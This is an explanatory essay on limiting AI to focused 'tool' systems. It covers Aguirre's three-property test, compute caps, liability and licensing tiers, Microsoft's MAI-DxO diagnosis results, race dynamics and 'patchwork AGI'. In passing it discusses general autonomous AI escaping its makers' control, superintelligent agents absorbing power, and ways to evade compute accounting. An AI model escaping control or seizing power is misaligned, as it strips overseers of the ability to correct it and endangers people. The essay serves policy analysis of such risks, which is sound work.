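Some people think developers should make focused systems as strong as possible and stop short of AGI, at least until somebody knows how to control it. They question whether society needs general AI. A hospital that can't predict when general AI will improve, for example, might not need it. It wants better diagnoses, safer prescribing and new drugs, and none of these obviously requires a machine that can also run a company.

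The argument for stopping at focused systems has two premises. The first is that most of what people hope to get from AI, such as cures, clean energy and new materials, needs depth in one domain. AlphaFold, for example, transformed the study of proteins without having abilities in other fields. The second is that the worst risks come from systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous at once. A chess engine can't escape its makers' control, because all it can do is choose chess moves. A system that outperforms experts at nearly everything and acts on its own could carry out plans that nobody foresaw. If both premises are true, stopping at focused systems would sacrifice few of the benefits and avoid the worst outcomes. Foresight Institute has published a scenario, the "Tool AI Pathway", in which powerful systems with limited agency deliver many of the benefits people associate with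 AGI.

### Aguirre's three-way test

The most detailed proposal comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, judges a system on three properties:

- Autonomy is strong if the system can take significant actions, or complete tasks with many steps, without much human oversight. Self-driving cars qualify.
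- Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, does things its developers never trained it for, and learns new tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 qualifies.
- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold qualifies.

Aguirre would close the "gates" to systems that are strong in all three, and to anything beyond them. He calls the systems he would still allow "Tool AI". These include focused systems, but also general models of roughly human ability that people can reliably control, so he would let development go further than the name suggests.

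He proposes four kinds of rule. Developers would report the computing power behind any large system. Governments would cap the total at 10²⁷ operations, more than anyone had used when he wrote, and the running speed at 10²⁰ operations a second. He estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second to run at the speed of human thought, so the speed cap would allow about 33,000 copies to work together.

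Under the third rule, a company whose system is strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if the company had been careful. The law already requires this of firms that transport explosives. Everyone involved in building the system would share responsibility, and executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable. Aguirre hopes that most companies would then choose not to build full AGI until they could make it safe.

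The fourth rule is a licensing scheme with five tiers.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A guarantee that the risk of major harm is limited, plus a kill switch that nobody can remove |
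| 4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Tier 3 requires a guarantee that nobody can yet give, but it is not an outright ban.

Aguirre thinks tools can also be harmful. *Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in Keep the Future Human, covers help for people making chemical weapons, large-scale impersonation, job losses and personalised manipulation. His answer to whether society can manage these risks is "a clear...maybe". He would also put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive, so he concedes that a system with deep expertise in the wrong domain can be dangerous without being general.

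### Humanist superintelligence

Microsoft has a looser version of the idea. In November 2025 its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a new research team to work on what he calls humanist superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes very advanced systems that work on particular problems, "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy. Suleyman's main reason is that a system designed to keep getting smarter would have to be continually contained, forever, and he has met nobody with a reassuring account of how to do that. He expects a series of domain-specific superintelligences to pose less severe problems.

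This is a preference about products, with no measurable limit attached. Two of Suleyman's three examples, medicine and clean energy, fit it well. The third is an AI companion for everyone, which would help people learn, work and feel supported, and so would have to be general. (Aguirre's more recent essays, which he discusses in Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements with Anthony Aguirre*, warn against a commercial race for people's attachment.)

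Microsoft is also building general models. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, interviewed Ali Farhadi, who now leads the superintelligence team, about taking the general-first route of developing the company's own frontier models and then tuning them for particular industries. The term "humanist superintelligence" therefore describes how Microsoft wants to use its models better than how it makes them.

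### Microsoft's diagnosis system

Suleyman's main evidence that domain-specific superintelligence is within reach is a medical system called MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the system and a benchmark built from difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the benchmark, a doctor or an AI system starts with little information, then asks questions and orders tests one step at a time before settling on a diagnosis. The benchmark measures accuracy and the cost of the investigation.

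MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of doctors. One questions the patient, another orders tests, and a third challenges the others' conclusions. The system weighs the cost of the next round of tests and can combine answers from several models.

Microsoft published a larger study in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 journal cases, compared with 36.1% for the doctors, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). On 325 emergency cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. Both tests were simulations with no real patients. The doctors were family doctors and general internists, each working alone with reference materials, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*. Hospitals send cases this hard to specialists or whole teams,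 but the study included no specialists.

The orchestrator can work with models from different companies, so the researchers could compare each model with and without it on the journal cases.

| General model | Alone | With MAI-DxO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 78.9% | About 83% | About 4 points |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 72% | Almost 87% | About 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 46.4% | Almost 69% | About 22 points |

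GPT-5 alone was 42.8 points ahead of the doctors, about nine tenths of MAI-DxO's lead. With GPT-5, the orchestrator's larger benefit was on cost, which fell from $8,400 to about $5,400 a case. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that the study credits most of the improvement to the underlying models. The orchestrator helped the other two models much more, though the models working alone had only a short, basic prompt, and a better one might have closed some of the gap. On emergency cases, the orchestrator made almost no difference. Microsoft attributes this to gains shrinking as models approach the highest possible score.

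MAI-DxO is focused only in how it is used. Microsoft built it from general models that had learned medicine along with many other subjects, and the same GPT-5 could also draft a contract. Its success is good evidence that a general model can be turned into a strong medical product, but little evidence about whether developers could have reached the same level without one.

Microsoft's next project, a healthcare model due in 2027, may be a better test of the focused approach. Microsoft is developing it with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, which argues that healthcare AI, unlike general-purpose AI, needs deep clinical context, an understanding of patients over time and validation in real use. The model would show what the focused approach can do if it is trained mainly on medical records, but it would be closer to MAI-DxO if it is a general model with added medical training.

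### Where to draw the line

A limit on generality needs a test that a regulator can apply. Aguirre uses computing power as the test, partly because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips and the machines that print them. He suggests building controls into the chips that would make them report their use, connect only to approved chips and stop working without a renewed licence.

But computing power measures the size of a system, and a small system can be broad. The cap would also weaken every year as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing power needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, after five years a run of about 10²⁵ operations would achieve what took 10²⁷ at the start. At the sixfold rate that Genewein and colleagues cite for modern models, the same improvement would take about two and a half years.

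This has already become a practical problem. Most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is a tenth of Aguirre's cap, and his safe harbour for small systems could start at about the same level. Unlike the usual accounting method, his also counts the computing power used to produce AI-written training data, so some of these models might have exceeded the threshold under his method. Still, a cap set in March 2025 would probably have done little to stop the models of 2026. Aguirre anticipated this and sees the cap as a way to gain time. He would let an international agency lower it, and accepts that computing power may eventually become a poor guide and that regulators would then need rules based on risk or ability.

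Regulators could instead restrict training data. One of the chip features Aguirre describes would give inspectors proof that a training run used a particular set of data and code. AlphaFold would pass such a check easily, because it learned from protein sequences and shapes. A medical model would be much harder to restrict this way, because any collection of medical papers large enough to train a good one also contains statistics, chemistry, law and a great deal of ordinary English. A developer could also ask a general model to write the "medical" data, which would give the new model some of the general model's breadth.

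Measuring breadth directly would best fit the purpose of the rule, but some systems are hard to classify. Aguirre lists MuZero as strongly general, although each trained copy plays only one game. The specialist materials model that Chen and colleagues trained still scored almost 80% on tests of general ability. A regulator assessing MAI-DxO would have to choose between testing the product, which only diagnoses, and testing the model inside it. Aguirre's definition favors testing the model, because a narrow system must be trained as well as designed for a limited set of tasks. Microsoft could say the system is passive if a doctor approves every step, but Aguirre requires a passive system to stay passive even after modest modification, and GPT-5 would struggle to meet that requirement.

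Aguirre's best reply is that a company seeking lighter liability would have to show that its system is narrow, and doubtful cases would stay under the stricter rules. Vague boundaries would then be less of a safety problem, but developers of useful products such as MAI-DxO would have more work to do.

### Depth without breadth

Some focused systems need very little general knowledge. Training AlphaFold, for example, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. But Aguirre himself warns that although driving looks like a narrow task, a self-driving car needs broad knowledge of the world to be reliable enough, because it will eventually meet a situation that nobody planned for. Medicine is more like driving than like protein folding, and in the earlier comparisons between specialist and general models, the general ones also did better on tasks that combined several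 skills.

As a compromise, he suggests that developers could split a fixed computing budget evenly between general training and one domain, which might produce superhuman skill there "backstopped by near-human general intelligence". That seems workable, and most of today's specialized scientific systems are already made in a similar way. However, the proposal then allows general systems of limited strength, and someone has to keep their general abilities from getting stronger.

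Stopping at focused systems has become harder since Aguirre wrote, because general models have improved so much that some may already be close to his third tier. He warned that it is exceedingly difficult to withdraw a system once people are using it, which suggests that a line drawn now would have to allow more capable systems than his did.

### Whether competitors would stop

A company or country that stopped alone could fall behind one that didn't. Suleyman acknowledges this as a collective action problem, since less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely. He calls for coordination between companies and governments but proposes no mechanism.

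The incentive to continue depends on what people expect superintelligence to do. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sort expert opinion into three groups. Believers in "dominance" expect the first country to build superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage, partly because AI that improves AI would widen its lead beyond anyone's reach. Believers in "extinction" largely agree about how fast and powerful the technology will be but expect people to lose control of it. Believers in "replacement" think AI will take over much human work without overturning politics or the economy. Several of the researchers work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, but the classification is useful even to readers who disagree with that campaign.

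The first two groups disagree mainly about control. If a government thinks it could control superintelligence, it has a strong reason to race, and an even stronger one if it suspects a rival of cheating. If it thinks nobody could control superintelligence, it would expect to gain nothing by winning. Aguirre argues for the second view. He describes an American race with China as a contest over "which nation superintelligence gets first", and a later essay announced by Keep the Future Human argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it. He therefore thinks the United States and China could each decide to stop out of self-interest, and then use the chip controls to check on each other. Instead of a race, he wants the American government to fund secure software, methods for proving that an AI system has a working off-switch, and scientific research with AI tools.

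The reply is consistent, but it works only if both governments are convinced of the danger. A government that thinks it has even a modest chance of keeping control might prefer that risk to trusting a rival, especially as better algorithms make secret training runs smaller and harder to detect. Governments that disagree about the danger need verification most but are least likely to agree to it.

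### Specialists that add up to a general system

Even if every company obeyed the rules, linking many permitted systems could produce a general one, as in the "patchwork AGI" that Tomašev and colleagues describe. Aguirre's accounting method addresses this by adding up all the computation that could have affected an output, including the training of every network involved. A thousand specialized systems trained with 10²⁴ operations each would together reach the 10²⁷ cap.

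Aguirre's method is clever, but it would miss groups of small systems. By his figures, about five million systems the size of AlphaFold would fit under the cap. His count also stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input. This is reasonable when a doctor rewrites a report before passing it on, but a company could exploit it by paying people to make changes that only look significant. If the specialized systems belong to different companies, each company may know only about its own exchanges, so nobody could add up the total.

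Like Drexler, whose Comprehensive AI Services he cites, Aguirre thinks limited systems could be combined into a highly general and highly capable one while people monitor how the parts communicate. He relies on that oversight, and on shared liability, to separate safe combinations from dangerous ones. This could work for a system that one company designs, but a network that forms through many small commercial decisions has no designer to hold to the standard. Liability could change companies' behaviour only after they noticed that they were part of the network.

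### The case for building general systems

One argument for going beyond focused systems is that a general system could use everything it knows at once. This would help with a hospital's hardest problems, which often cross domains, as when a patient has three diseases and takes nine medicines. Aguirre replies that human experts with better tools can combine this knowledge. "To do better nuclear physics", he writes, "we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist", because there already are nuclear physicists. This reply is less persuasive where experts are scarce, and most of the world's patients have no specialist who could use such tools.

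Aguirre admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but he argues that waiting is still better because almost everyone could enjoy the benefits later. For a rough calculation, suppose very generously that AGI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die during a ten-year wait, or roughly 7% of the people now alive. If only people now alive count, the wait is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about seven percentage points. The case for waiting is much stronger if future generations also count or if AGI would prevent only some deaths.

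Expert estimates of the risk fall on both sides of that figure. Amadori and colleagues list 50% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei (including deliberate misuse) and zero from Yann LeCun. If LeCun is right, a pause would have drawbacks and no benefit. Someone who agrees with Hinton should be willing to wait for decades, provided that researchers used the time to learn how to control these systems and that everyone else waited too.

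Supporters of the dominance view add that a leading democratic alliance could use its lead to persuade other countries to accept limits. Under that plan, too, most of the world would not build superintelligence, but the alliance would have to build it first and keep control of it. Amadori and colleagues warn that even after such a victory, whoever controlled the system inside the winning country could use it to escape democratic checks.
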